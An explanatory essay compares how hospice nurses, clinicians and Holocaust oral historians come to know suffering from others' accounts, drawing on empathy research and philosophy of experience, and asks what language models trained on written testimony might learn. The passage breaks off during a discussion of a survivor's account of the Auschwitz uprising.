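# Knowing suffering secondhand: clinicians, hospice workers, oral historians and the comparison with language models

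## What it means to know suffering secondhand

To know suffering secondhand is to learn about a hardship from other people's accounts, or from watching them, without going through it. Doctors, nurses, hospice workers and oral historians (researchers who record people's spoken memories) all depend on this kind of knowledge, and some of them hear thousands of accounts of illness, dying or atrocity over a career. Philosophers ask how much of an experience words can carry from one person to another. Psychologists measure how well people read each other's feelings, and medical researchers study how the work affects the people who do it. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn about suffering mostly from written accounts, so the human cases may offer some guide to what a model could learn that way.

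Heather Meyerend worked as a hospice nurse, caring for people near death, for just over thirty years until she retired in 2021. Under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, a hospice patient must have six months or less to live and in most cases agree to forgo treatment aimed at a cure, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *My soul and my role aligned* (2018). On What It's Like To Be, a podcast about occupations, Meyerend said she saw three or four patients on an ordinary day and sometimes stayed for hours.

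People say that someone who has spent a career with dying people understands dying, but also that she has grown used to it. Professionals say both about themselves. Smith (2025) wrote in *The quiet work of dying* that he had sat beside hundreds of deaths in eight years as a hospice nurse and manager, and that each one took something from him and deepened his understanding of what it means to live. A palliative care worker in Hong Kong, interviewed in *I’m not an anxious person*, valued the job for the chance to understand more about death and dying. But Oware, Iddrisu and colleagues (2024) interviewed twenty nurses and midwives who cared for women with advanced cervical cancer in Ghana for *Personal and workplace factors influencing the resilience of nurses caring for women*, and found that emotional numbness was one of the things that kept them going.

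Care workers who say they are "used to" death may mean that they have gone numb or that they have accepted it, and an outsider who hears only the phrase cannot tell which. In *Grief experience among ICU staff with loss of family members*, an intensive care worker in Iran said that the first deaths had terrified the staff, who then went numb and became used to it. In *Nursing home staff’s reasoning about providing palliative care following an educational intervention*, a staff member who spoke of becoming used to death meant that it had stopped being a shock and become something they could manage.

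These workers' claims to understand suffering need some care too, because much of what they say they learned is about themselves. *The construction of the health professional in palliative care contexts*, a review of research on palliative staff, reports less anxiety about their own deaths and more reflection on the meaning of life. Those may be real gains, but they aren't evidence that a nurse knows what a patient is going through.

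Meyerend fits neither description well. She read the interviewer a journal entry about a day when she attended three dying people, two in a hospital and one at home. The day had overwhelmed her, and she wanted only to go home and watch a film or eat ice cream. Researchers call the lasting form of such depletion compassion fatigue. They describe it as exhaustion and a reduced capacity to care, and attribute it to prolonged work with people who suffer.

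### Testimony, self-report and empathy

Testimony is what a person says or writes about their own experience and offers as true. It doesn't have to be given under oath or in court. For example, a patient gives testimony when she tells a nurse that she dreads falling asleep because she might not wake up.

A self-report is a person's own rating or description of their state, such as a pain score of seven out of ten. Researchers use it as the standard for checking an outsider's judgment because nobody else has better access to the state, but a self-report can still mislead. Meyerend once looked after a man in his fifties who was dying of cancer and whose wife forbade anyone to say the word "cancer" in front of him. He could have reported his pain well, but anything he said about his hopes or plans would have been based on a false understanding of his illness.

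Empathy is harder to define. *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* cites the psychologist Daniel Batson, who counted eight definitions in current use. Two of them matter here. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Some researchers define affective empathy more strictly. McKenzie, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, require that the observer's emotion parallel the other person's. By that definition, a nurse who feels powerless beside a frightened patient has an emotional reaction but no affective empathy, since powerlessness is not fear. The looser definition suits clinical work better, because clinician and patient are rarely in the same position.

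Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's ratings of someone's feelings match that person's own ratings. In the usual experiment, an observer watches a video of a person talking, the "target", and rates moment by moment how the target seems to feel. The target has already rated their own feelings in the same way. In *Tracking emotions in the brain*, the scale runs from 1 (no emotion) to 9 (very strong emotion). After each clip, the observers also name the emotion that the target felt most strongly, which tests cognitive empathy, and the emotion that they felt most strongly themselves, which tests affective empathy.

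To score accuracy, researchers compute the correlation between the two series of ratings. In *Not As Good as You Think?* they first averaged each series over two-second periods. If tᵢ is the target's rating in period i, oᵢ the observer's, and t̄ and ō are the averages over the whole clip, the score is

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(oᵢ − ō)²]

which runs from −1 to 1. This has a consequence that matters a good deal for suffering. Suppose that the target's ratings over four periods are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the observer's are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then r equals 1, a perfect score, although the observer has put the feeling at half its strength throughout. The correlation rewards an observer for noticing when a feeling rises and falls. It does not penalise a steady underestimate, and so a clinician could score well and still think every patient's distress milder than it is.

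Researchers have applied the same scheme to pain. *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* measures accuracy by comparing observers' ratings of another person's pain with that person's own ratings. It measures affective empathy by comparing the unpleasantness the observers themselves felt with those same pain ratings.

According to the review *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations*, some studies treat empathic accuracy as a measure of cognitive empathy and others treat it as partly affective, while Harvey and colleagues call it the product of both. It seems simplest to treat accuracy as a result that a person might reach by inference, shared feeling or a mixture of the two. People's beliefs about their own empathy are a poor guide to their accuracy. *Not As Good as You Think?* found that people who tend to feel more positive emotion rated themselves as more empathic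 but performed worse. A professional's confidence that she understands her patients therefore needs checking with the patients.

### Four achievements

"She understands suffering" can credit a person with at least four different achievements: recognition, prediction, imagination and response.

Recognition means being able to describe suffering and notice it when it is there. Meyerend once visited a 48-year-old woman she had never met. The woman's mother answered the door in a mask so that her daughter would not catch her cold. Meyerend saw at a glance that the daughter was dying. She knew the signs from years of visits: purplish-red mottling on the feet and legs, a tinge of blue at the nail beds, shallow breathing and little response. But recognising dying is not quite the same as recognising suffering. The gurgling breath that frightens families comes from mucus the patient is too weak to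 cough up, and the sound alone does not show how much the patient feels.

Prediction means correctly saying what the sufferer would say or choose. Meyerend helped another of her patients a great deal despite failing to predict what the patient would do. The patient, a Catholic woman with ALS (a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles), had broken with her daughter and did not want her at the funeral. Meyerend read her the line of the Lord's Prayer about forgiving those who trespass against us and suggested that she get in touch with her daughter, but had little hope that she would. About a week later the woman told Meyerend that she had called her daughter and made peace, and Meyerend was "kinda shocked".

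Imagination here means forming an idea of how the suffering feels from the inside. Philosophers distinguish what-it-is-like knowledge, or knowing how an experience feels to the person who has it, from knowing facts about it. In *Hospice nurses’ emotional challenges in their encounters with the dying*, Ingebretsen and Sagbakken (2016) interviewed ten nurses at two Danish hospices. One held her fingers about a centimetre apart and said that sensing this much gave her "a tiny little impression" of what patients and relatives were living through. Another had a patient of her own age, a father, who kept telling her that he was not afraid to die but did not want to. She eventually answered that she would not want to die and leave her children either. Her similarity to him made the conversation both difficult and possible. It could also have misled her, because a person who imagines herself in someone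 else's place learns what she would feel there, which may differ from what he feels.

Response means doing what helps. A young woman asked one of the Danish nurses whether she was about to die. The nurse considered the answers she had been trained to give, but instead asked the woman what she thought. The woman said she believed so, and died while the nurse held her. Response also depends on things outside the helper's mind. On the day Meyerend describes in her journal, she stood beside a dying woman who needed morphine but could not get it for her immediately because the hospital's computer had rejected the doctor's order.

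Strong feeling can even make people respond worse to suffering. Nurses in the Danish study described "technical busyness", in which a nurse who cannot bear a conversation keeps busy with tasks so that the wife at the bedside does not dare to ask anything. They also described "wearing a coat", which means being constantly sweet and never touching on anything severe. A nurse who does either may be avoiding the suffering because she recognises it very well.

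The empathy measures test only part of this knowledge. An empathic accuracy score measures how well an observer recognizes feelings, and only those during a few minutes of video. It does not test whether the observer could predict a choice about treatment, which depends on what the person values, or whether the observer would do anything useful. The same four tests apply to doctors, hospice workers, oral historians and language models, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

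### What each profession has to go on

The professions differ in what they learn about other people's suffering and what they use it for. The table gives the typical case for each, but individual practice varies widely.

| | Speech | Sight of the body | Repeated meetings | Knowledge of outcomes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | Short consultations, largely answers to questions | Examination, scans and tests | Often few | Good for the disease, patchier for the life afterwards | Treatment |
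| Hospice nurse | Long talk with patient and family, often at home | Close, and by touch | Visits over days, weeks or months | Knows of the death, often sees it | Comfort |
| Oral historian | Long recorded accounts, often of events decades past | Sees the speaker, not the events | One session or several | Hears from those who survived | Record |

A professional's purpose affects what they hear. Meyerend sat down and asked how the night had been before she took any vital signs, and she waited until a patient knew her to ask about fear and coping. She often heard the serious question just as she was leaving. A doctor with ten minutes and a treatment to choose has good reason to ask different questions, and will hear different testimony as a result.

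Outcomes matter because people improve their judgments by finding out when they were wrong. The woman with ALS corrected Meyerend within a week. Nobody can correct a hospice nurse about the experience of death itself, however many deaths she attends. Oral historians have a related gap, since they cannot interview the people an atrocity killed.

Few of these people are complete outsiders to suffering. Nearly every adult has been in pain and has lost someone, and professionals often draw on that experience. Meyerend advised a hospice nurse to ask herself how she would want to be treated in the patient's position. When a patient's daughter was screaming, one of the Danish nurses thought she would have reacted the same way if the patient had been her own mother. The intensive care staff in the Iranian study had lost relatives during the COVID-19 pandemic while they nursed other people's. "Secondhand"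 therefore describes a person's relation to one particular hardship. A nurse may know cancer only secondhand but draw on her own grief to make sense of it.

### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After enough training, a model that receives "the pain kept me awake all" will put a high probability on "night". The model picks up regularities in how people write about pain because they help predict the text, without anyone having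 to explain what pain is. A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers, then collect ratings of its own answers and adjust the parameters to favour the kind that rate well. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, credit post-training with adapting models to follow instructions and avoid harmful content.

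Post-training can also damage what a model learned in earlier training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gave a model with eight billion parameters additional training meant to instil compassion, including for animals, then trained it further on either general helpfulness or programming. On a test of moral reasoning, the programming training raised scores by 8.3 percentage points on English questions and 9.9 on questions in other languages, and the helpfulness training did worse. This was a single small model, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. The result is still a reason not to treat a finished model's answers about suffering as a direct product of the accounts in its pretraining text.

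Language models are trained on large collections of web pages and books, which include more memoirs of illness, posts by bereaved people and testimony from survivors than any nurse or historian could read in a lifetime. People disagree about whether training on so many accounts could make a model a competent judge of moral questions about suffering, such as whose pain should come first or when prolonging a life does more harm than good.

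There is evidence for both answers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning was rated at or above the human level under favourable conditions. It also cites Shaw and colleagues, who found that morally irrelevant emotional detail could shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is a particular problem for judging accounts of suffering, which are full of emotional detail, some of it morally relevant and some not. The paper also cautions that some low scores result from ambiguous wording or a marking scheme that covers too few of the relevant considerations, rather than from a model's failure to identify what is morally at stake.

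*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sceptical side. It points out that accounts of human moral judgment usually include feeling, bodily experience and taking part in a community's moral life, as well as inference. It also describes the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. How much the missing feeling matters depends on which of the four achievements moral judgment requires. If judging suffering requires only recognition and prediction, a model might qualify on its record, which researchers can test. A good record may not be enough if the judge also needs to imagine the suffering from the inside.

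The facsimile problem also arises with people, since a nurse can produce the right words without engaging with the patient. Her colleagues can detect this by watching how she responds when a patient says something that no routine covers. That test is harder to set for a language model because its training text is so large that few people can be sure which situations it leaves out.

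## Whether words can convey what an experience is like

Many philosophers hold that a person can learn any number of facts about an experience from other people, but can learn how it feels only by having it. If they are right, a hospice nurse could become excellent at recognising suffering and predicting what her patients will say without knowing how that suffering feels.

### The case against words

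The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has normal eyesight but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. From black-and-white books and lectures she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the brain of someone who sees red. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what seeing red is like.

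Jackson used this to argue against physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, Mary knows the complete physical truth inside the room and learns a new truth outside it, so the complete physical truth is not the whole truth. Only part of this argument matters for testimony.

1. Inside the room, Mary has every description of seeing red that books and lectures can give her.
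2. She does not know what seeing red is like until she sees it.
3. So no description is enough to give a person that knowledge.
4. Suffering resembles seeing red in this respect.
5. So no description of suffering is enough to tell a listener what it is like.

Jackson later gave up his own argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He came to think that someone who knew enough about the physical world could in principle deduce the redness of red. This hardly helps a listener, because no patient's account contains nearly that much information. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, observes that even most of Jackson's opponents agree that Mary cannot know what seeing colour is like before she sees it. It is more promising to dispute the claim that suffering resembles seeing red.

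Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like To Be a Bat?* (1974) gives a reason to doubt that imagination can supply what words leave out. A creature has conscious experience, he wrote, if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Bats find their way by the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. Nagel argued that imagination draws on the imaginer's own experience, and that no addition, subtraction or alteration can turn human experience into a bat's. A patient is much more like his nurse than a bat is, so she may be able to imagine his experience by altering her own, but she still has only her own experience to work from.

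L. A. Paul applied the argument to ordinary life in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes her point of view so much that even her core preferences may change. Her examples include tasting durian (a pungent fruit unlike most others), becoming a parent, going to war and having major surgery. Paul holds that nobody can know what a new kind of experience is like before having it, and that many of life's largest events are of a new kind for the people who face them. She concludes that stories and testimony cannot prepare anyone for these events, so it is hard to see how a person could rationally choose one based on how it would feel.

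An essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering takes an even bleaker view of severe pain, arguing that words only point to things the listener has already felt and that even the sufferer cannot summon the feeling afterwards. The writer once spent a week hiking in Alaska on roughly 1,300 calories a day, probably less than half of what he was burning, and the hunger made it perhaps the worst week of his life. Years later, he could not bring back the urgency of that hunger, and he noticed that he was telling it as a funny story. If he is right, recovered patients cannot summon their own past pain either, and having been through something gives a smaller advantage than Mary's case suggests.

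### Degrees of knowing

The philosopher David Lewis thought that what Mary gains is the ability to imagine, remember and recognise the experience of seeing red. He held that having the experience is the best way to gain these abilities and, leaving aside magic and future brain surgery, perhaps the only way. Abilities come in degrees, and Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, builds on this to argue that knowledge of what an experience is like does too.

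Cath starts from two conditions for knowing what an experience is like, both of which seem right. A person must have had the experience, and she must know an answer to the question "What is it like?" Testimony seems useless for meeting the first condition, because nobody can give someone else an experience by describing it. But people pass on answers to questions all the time, so the second condition makes testimony seem useful.

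Cath's solution is to distinguish three grades of knowledge, which he illustrates with going to war. A veteran has gold knowledge because her idea of how war feels comes from her own experience of it. Someone who has only read or heard about war can have bronze knowledge. She knows truths about how it feels, such as that some soldiers feel elation in combat, but can't connect them to anything she has felt herself. Silver knowledge falls between the two. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has treated terrible injuries and dealt with people in shock, so she can connect parts of a soldier's memoir to her own feelings in those situations.

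Testimony can pass on bronze knowledge directly. It cannot pass on silver knowledge, but the listener can learn from it which of her own experiences to draw on and how to change them. Bronze knowledge can be extensive. Cath says that Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has not been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans, knows what war is like better than he does. Many oral historians are in a similar position.

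Gold knowledge isn't always better than silver. Cath compares someone who has often been in a room but has severe aphantasia, and so can barely form mental images, with someone who has seen only a photograph of the room but pictures things vividly. The second person may be better at imagining what it is like to look around the room. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, also argues that this knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. In an example of his that Cath retells, a woman from a black-and-white room spends five minutes a day looking at a hundred labelled shades of red, then has to identify them without the labels. She sees scarlet on the first day but does very badly at the task, and improves only with practice, so knowing an experience well must take more than having had it.

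Patients may resent it when a doctor says "I know what you're going through." According to Cath, the sentence ordinarily implies that the doctor has been through it herself, which is false and can sound arrogant. A doctor who says she has some idea of it makes a weaker claim that may well be true. Cath also thinks people sometimes have a duty to try to understand another person's experience. Someone whose partner has a serious disability, for example, ought to learn something of what that is like, although the knowledge will be partial.

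### Building an unfamiliar state from familiar parts

Kind calls the process behind silver knowledge "imaginative scaffolding". A person starts with experiences she has had and adds, removes or changes parts until she can imagine one she has not had. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out roughly what a hike to an oasis would be like. Kind argues that people can imagine parental love, one of Paul's main examples, the same way, starting from their love for parents, friends, partners and pets. She also doubts that anyone can say clearly which experiences are of a new type. Climbers describe Everest as life-changing, for example, even though an experienced mountaineer has already known cold, danger, exhaustion and thin air.

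Kind thinks that imagining is a skill and that most people give up on a hard case after a few minutes. She cites Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designed more humane cattle-handling equipment by picturing it from the animal's position and running it in her head. This example is of limited help with suffering, because Grandin could watch whether the cattle moved through the equipment, whereas a nurse who imagines a patient's dread can check it only against the patient's word. Kind also reports that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before becoming parents and said afterward that they had got it about right. This is weak evidence, because they were relying on their memory of what they had imagined.

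Werner's chapter *Tell me, how does it feel?* (2023) applies scaffolding to other people's descriptions. She distinguishes atomic states, which have no parts that can be felt separately, from complex states, which combine several perceptions, emotions and thoughts. She accepts that nobody can learn what an atomic state is like from a description, and she counts colours, tastes and many emotions as atomic. But if a listener has felt each part of a complex state before, a good description works like an instruction manual for putting those parts together.

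How close she gets depends on how many of the parts she knows from experience, how rich the description is and how faithfully she follows it. She needs to follow it faithfully because people are poor at predicting their own reactions and tend to imagine how they ought to feel. Werner's point is a reason to be cautious about Meyerend's advice that a nurse should ask how she would want to be treated in the patient's position. It also applies to fellow sufferers, since two people who have both "been to war" have shared an outward situation but may have felt quite different things.

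Novels are less reliable guides to what an experience is like. Werner cites the writer George Saunders, who based a sexist barber on a real man, then made the character more sympathetic by adding traits from his own life. A reader can't tell which of such a character's feelings belonged to a real person.

Breathlessness shows how far the method can go. Suppose that a man with advanced lung disease tells a healthy nurse that he wakes at night and cannot get enough air. She can build up much of this from sensations she knows:

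- She has held her breath and felt the urge to breathe become hard to resist.
- She has climbed stairs too fast and felt her chest labour.
- She has worn something too tight around her ribs.
- She has woken in the dark, frightened and confused.

She can use the man's description to work out how to combine and adjust these. He feels the urge even though he is breathing as hard as he can, it lasts for twenty minutes, and he is too tired to sit up.

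The fear is harder to convey. Whenever the nurse held her breath, she knew she could breathe again. The man cannot end his breathlessness, and he thinks that one night it will kill him. The nurse can understand that thought, but if she has never believed she was about to die, she may have no such fear of her own to draw on. Cath discusses a similar problem with a charity event in 2017 at which chief executives wore virtual-reality headsets to simulate homelessness. They knew the simulation was not real and that they could take the headsets off.

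Even if the nurse has felt mortal fear, in a car crash for example, she may still underestimate the patient's breathlessness. Werner assumes that the feeling of a complex state is made up of the feelings of its parts. But fear makes people breathe faster and attend more closely to each breath, so the urge to breathe may feel different when a person is afraid. Someone who learned the parts on separate occasions might combine them correctly and still imagine a milder state than the patient's. Scaffolding therefore gives the nurse an approximate idea of his breathlessness, and a reason to ask about his fear rather than assume she knows what it is like.

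### Passing as someone who has had the experience

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for fluency in the language of a practice or experience that a person gains by talking with people who know it firsthand, without having firsthand knowledge herself. Collins spent so long among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves that, according to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, he could essentially pass as one of them.

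They test for it with an imitation game, a forerunner of the Turing test. In the version that Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes, a judge puts open-ended questions to two people, one a full member of some group and the other a person who has only learned its language. The judge tries to tell from the answers which is which. A judge who guessed would be right about half the time, so the pretender succeeds if judges do no better than that.

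Collins, Evans and colleagues tried this with colour-blindness in *Experiments with interactional expertise*. In one arrangement, a judge with normal colour vision questioned a colour-blind person pretending to have normal colour vision and a person who did have it. Mind Hacks reports that judges could not tell the two apart by talking to them about colour. When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind and the judge was colour-blind, the pretenders were easier to catch.

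The difference comes from how much each group has heard the other talk. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. They learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that some colours clash, and other people correct their mistakes. People with normal vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss how they tell whether meat is cooked or whether the light on a charger has changed. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) makes the general claim that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but an individual can learn it without having such a body.

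Healthy clinicians start at a disadvantage compared with their patients, who were once healthy themselves and know how healthy people talk. A healthy person may have heard very little from the dying. A hospice nurse can make up the difference because she spends years talking with dying people, who can correct her when she misunderstands. Someone who only reads memoirs doesn't get those corrections.

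A colour-blind man who passes the test still cannot see the difference between certain reds and greens. He has much bronze knowledge, but the judge cannot distinguish it from gold because she has only his words to go on. So fluency is poor evidence that a speaker can imagine an experience from the inside, although it may be good evidence that she can recognise it in others and talk about it usefully. The distinction between fluent talkers and full practitioners also needs to be more precise. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls it fruitful, but finds substantial inconsistencies and vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it.

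### Whether full understanding rules out indifference

Gularte (2023) argues in *Suffering is bad* that nobody who fully understands that another person is suffering can be indifferent to it. He imagines a version of the emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims feel and enjoys it, and he thinks such a person is impossible.

He begins with a person's own suffering, which always has some overall degree of unpleasantness. Valuing something, or being neutral about it, partly means being disposed to feel pleased or neutral when confronted with it. But if a grieving man came to feel that way about his grief while he was in it, the whole experience would become less unpleasant and would no longer be the same grief. Being against it is the only attitude that leaves it unchanged, because suffering already includes an aversion to the feeling.

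Gularte then extends this to other people. He argues that to understand an experience fully, a person must have something of its feel in mind at that moment. If Mary went back to her room and forgot how blue looked, she would understand blue less well than when she was looking at the sky. To understand that Job is grieving, a person must therefore feel an imagined grief that represents Job's. If Caligula felt any pleasure or indifference, the grief he imagined would be milder than Job's and would no longer represent what Job feels.

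If Gularte is right, a detached expert who considers a patient's pain and is truly indifferent to it doesn't fully understand it, however much she knows. But a surgeon who feels calm during an operation need not be indifferent. Being against suffering is a disposition, and she might feel it plainly if she stopped to imagine the patient's pain. Gularte also limits his claim to people who form some attitude to the suffering, and a surgeon absorbed in her work may form none. He leaves open what anyone is obliged to do about suffering. The Danish nurses who hid in "technical busyness" were hardly indifferent, but they gave the family little help.

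A critic can reject the premise that Gularte says most needs support, that knowing what an experience is like requires a feeling in the moment. On Lewis's account, someone who can imagine grief whenever she chooses already knows what it is like, just as a sleeping pianist still knows how to play. By that standard, an expert could understand her patients' suffering without being moved by it. Gularte's standard is so high that even a patient who calmly recalls his own pain from last year fails to meet it.

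The critic can also question whether an imagined feeling has to blend with everything else in the imaginer's mind. Gularte expects this objection and replies that two feelings in one unified mind must both contribute to its overall tone. But memory seems to work differently. A woman who is delighted to have left her first job can still recall exactly how miserable she was in it. Gularte himself compares imagining another person's experience to remembering one's own. If a cheerful person can remember misery accurately, Caligula might be able to imagine it accurately despite his cruelty.

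The argument is hard to apply to real professionals. If researchers found a nurse who described her patients' suffering accurately but did not care about it, Gularte could reply that she did not fully understand it, though her patients could still confirm that her descriptions were right.

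## How oral historians learn about atrocity from survivors

Oral historians who interview Holocaust survivors usually hear about events that happened decades earlier. They can compare an account with documents and other people's accounts, but they have only the survivor's word for how it felt. Interviewers also influence what survivors say, because people describing an atrocity judge who is listening and how much the listener can bear. The Conversation's *80 years later, scholarship is breaking silence on women’s suffering and strength* describes an interview with Adek Stein, a survivor from Bialystok in Poland, for the USC Shoah Foundation, an archive in Los Angeles. Stein struggled with a question about sexual violence and looked anxiously around at his small audience. He might have left the subject out if the interviewer had not asked.

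### Twenty years of interviews with the same people

The psychologist Henry Greenspan began interviewing survivors in the late 1970s and was still talking with a few of them two decades later. Greenspan (2001), in *The Awakening of Memory*, explains that some things take more than one conversation to say, because both people need time to think and to learn to trust each other. He reviewed the tapes between meetings and sometimes brought them so he and the survivor could listen to a passage together. He usually prefers "recounting" to "testimony", which suggests to him a fixed, finished statement.

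In her first interview with Greenspan, Agi Rubin said that she had hidden her memories from herself for years. For their third interview, she looked through her old diary. She had started it in 1945, aged fifteen, within forty-eight hours of surviving a death march. In it she described a room full of French, Yugoslav and British soldiers, all former prisoners of war, who wanted to know what had happened to her. She and the other survivors of Birkenau, the part of Auschwitz where most of the gas chambers stood, told everybody about the crematorium, "whether we want to or not". A year later, far from those first listeners, she wrote that she was choking on her own cry. People in the United States expected her to forget, so she discussed what had happened only in her diary and in letters to people she trusted.

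Rubin had talked freely as a girl, stopped when she ran out of willing listeners, and then forgotten that she had ever talked. A single interview would have recorded only that she didn't remember talking. Her diary makes this account unusually reliable. Without such a record, a memory that a survivor first mentions in a third conversation may partly reflect the interviewer's interest in it.

Almost all the survivors Greenspan came to know well remembered trying to write or talk about their experiences soon after liberation. Early collections support their accounts. Projects in Germany, Poland and Hungary alone gathered about 10,000 testimonies in the first few years, and survivors published more memoirs between 1945 and 1947 than in any other three-year period until the end of the 1970s. Then the public lost interest. In 1947 American editors told David Boder, a psychologist who had recorded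 survivors in Europe the year before, that readers had had enough of Nazi atrocities. According to Karpf in *Chain of Testimony*, Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, found speaking without being listened to almost as painful as the camp had been.

### Archives of single interviews

In the largest collections of recorded testimony, most witnesses were interviewed only once. In 1979, survivors and other volunteers in New Haven started what became the Fortunoff Video Archive. Yale University now holds its roughly 4,400 interviews, which total more than 11,000 hours. The archive's director, Stephen Naron, describes its methods in a chapter of *Bildungsarbeit mit Zeugnissen Band 4*. Trainee interviewers spent six weeks reading history and memoirs, attending lectures and analysing recordings. In the studio, interviewers must not take notes, break eye contact or look at a watch.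 The witness introduces herself, begins with her earliest memories and may move back and forth in time. The interviewer asks only about times and places, and words the questions so that the witness can easily say she doesn't know: "Do you happen to remember the name of the camp?" Naron warns that a witness who is asked too many questions becomes passive and waits for the next one.

The film director Steven Spielberg founded the Shoah Foundation in 1994, and by 1999 its interviewers had recorded over 50,000 survivors. Before each interview, they filled in a long questionnaire with the survivor. On camera, they went through the survivor's life in order, spending roughly a fifth of the time on the years before the war, three fifths on the war and a fifth on the years since. Many interviews end with the survivor's family joining her on camera. *Bildungsarbeit mit Zeugnissen* also cites the historian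 Jan Taubitz, who argues that Holocaust interviews unconsciously borrowed from popular culture. He finds that since the American television series *Holocaust* aired in the late 1970s, these interviews have typically moved from life before the war through persecution to life afterwards, often with a conciliatory ending. Ending an interview with the survivor's family may make her seem more reconciled to the past than she is.

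An archive of this size lets a historian compare what hundreds of people say about the same camp, which Greenspan could not do with the survivors he knew well. But a single interview gives the witness fewer chances to correct the listener. Greenspan reports that when Boder confused Belzec, a death camp in Poland, with Belsen, a concentration camp in Germany, his interviewee urgently corrected him. An interviewer who says as little as the Fortunoff rules recommend could share Boder's confusion without the witness noticing.

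### Deep memory and the wish for uplift

Lawrence Langer, an American literary scholar, conducted 88 of the Fortunoff interviews and watched hundreds more for his book *Holocaust Testimonies* (1991). He took his central idea, the distinction between common and deep memory, from Charlotte Delbo, a member of the French Resistance who survived Auschwitz. In common memory, survivors place the camp between a before and an after, and describe it from their present lives. In deep memory, they relive the camp as it was, with no sense that it is over. Delbo used the example of thirst. When she said she was thirsty and wanted a cup of tea, she meant ordinary thirst. In dreams she felt the thirst of Auschwitz again in her body, and the everyday word did not convey it.

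Langer often returns to the testimony of Bessie K., who waited in a long line with her baby hidden under her arm. The baby coughed, and an officer asked what she was carrying. She said that was the last time she saw the baby, whom she called "my bundle". Langer thinks the moment has neither a past nor a future for her. If he is right, an interviewer who asks how she got over it has misunderstood what she said.

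Langer has little patience with listeners who want such accounts to show the strength of the human spirit. He attributes survival to luck, because many of those who died had struggled just as hard to live. He coined the phrase "choiceless choice" for decisions in which every option was terrible. For example, a woman in a ghetto might have enough medicine for only one person when both her husband and his brother were ill. Someone who praises her courage or blames her for her decision is treating it as an ordinary choice. Langer once interviewed a man who, on arriving at a camp, had told his brother to join their parents, not knowing where the guards were sending them. Forty years later the man still said that he had killed his brother. Langer thought he was wrong to blame himself but did not argue with him.

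A listener can also be too suspicious of hope. Reuben, another survivor whom Greenspan interviewed, called himself a lost soul who belonged in neither the old world nor the new. Yet soon after the war he had written articles for a Yiddish newspaper about the survival of the Jewish people, and he remembered them as hopeful. A listener who assumed that any hope was false would have missed hope that Reuben really felt.

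Other scholars object that Langer treated videotape as if it gave direct access to memory, when the interviewer, the setting and the date all affect what a witness says. Langer did not claim to understand survivors fully. Noah Shenker, who studies Holocaust testimony, reads him as saying that listeners have a duty to try and must admit that they cannot fully succeed.

### What survivors think a listener cannot know

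In *Concentration Camps*, Wachsmann describes a conversation among women prisoners in Auschwitz about how they could explain the camp to outsiders. One suggested a film that followed an inmate to the crematorium. Another added that the audience should first have to stand outside the cinema for hours at night, without warm clothes, food or drink, as prisoners did at roll call. The women then realised that even this would fail, and fell silent. Cold and hunger could help an outsider imagine a roll call, but the cinema audience would know that they would go home afterwards.

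Chaim Engel, who took part in the uprising at the Sobibor death camp, told Langer that he could describe it a hundred times and someone who had not been there still would not understand. He talked anyway, because he wanted people to know what had happened. In Cath's terms, he thought he could pass on only bronze knowledge.

In *The Drowned and the Saved*, Levi argued that survivors are not the true witnesses, because the people who experienced the worst of the camps died there or came back unable to speak. Many survivors had some skill, privilege or luck that most prisoners lacked. Levi's own training as a chemist got him a place in a camp laboratory. Even a historian who understood every survivor perfectly would therefore have an unrepresentative sample, and recording more survivors would not correct it.

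### Four chimneys or one

The best-known dispute about what a listener can learn from testimony concerns a woman's description of chimneys during the Auschwitz uprising of October 1944, when prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria attacked their guards and set fire to one of the buildings. Dori Laub, a psychiatrist who helped found the Fortunoff archive, was himself a child survivor from Czernowitz, then in Romania. In a 1992 essay, he described interviewing the woman, who was in her late sixties. She spoke almost in a whisper until she came to the uprising, then suddenly became intense and said she had seen four chimneys going up in flames and exploding.

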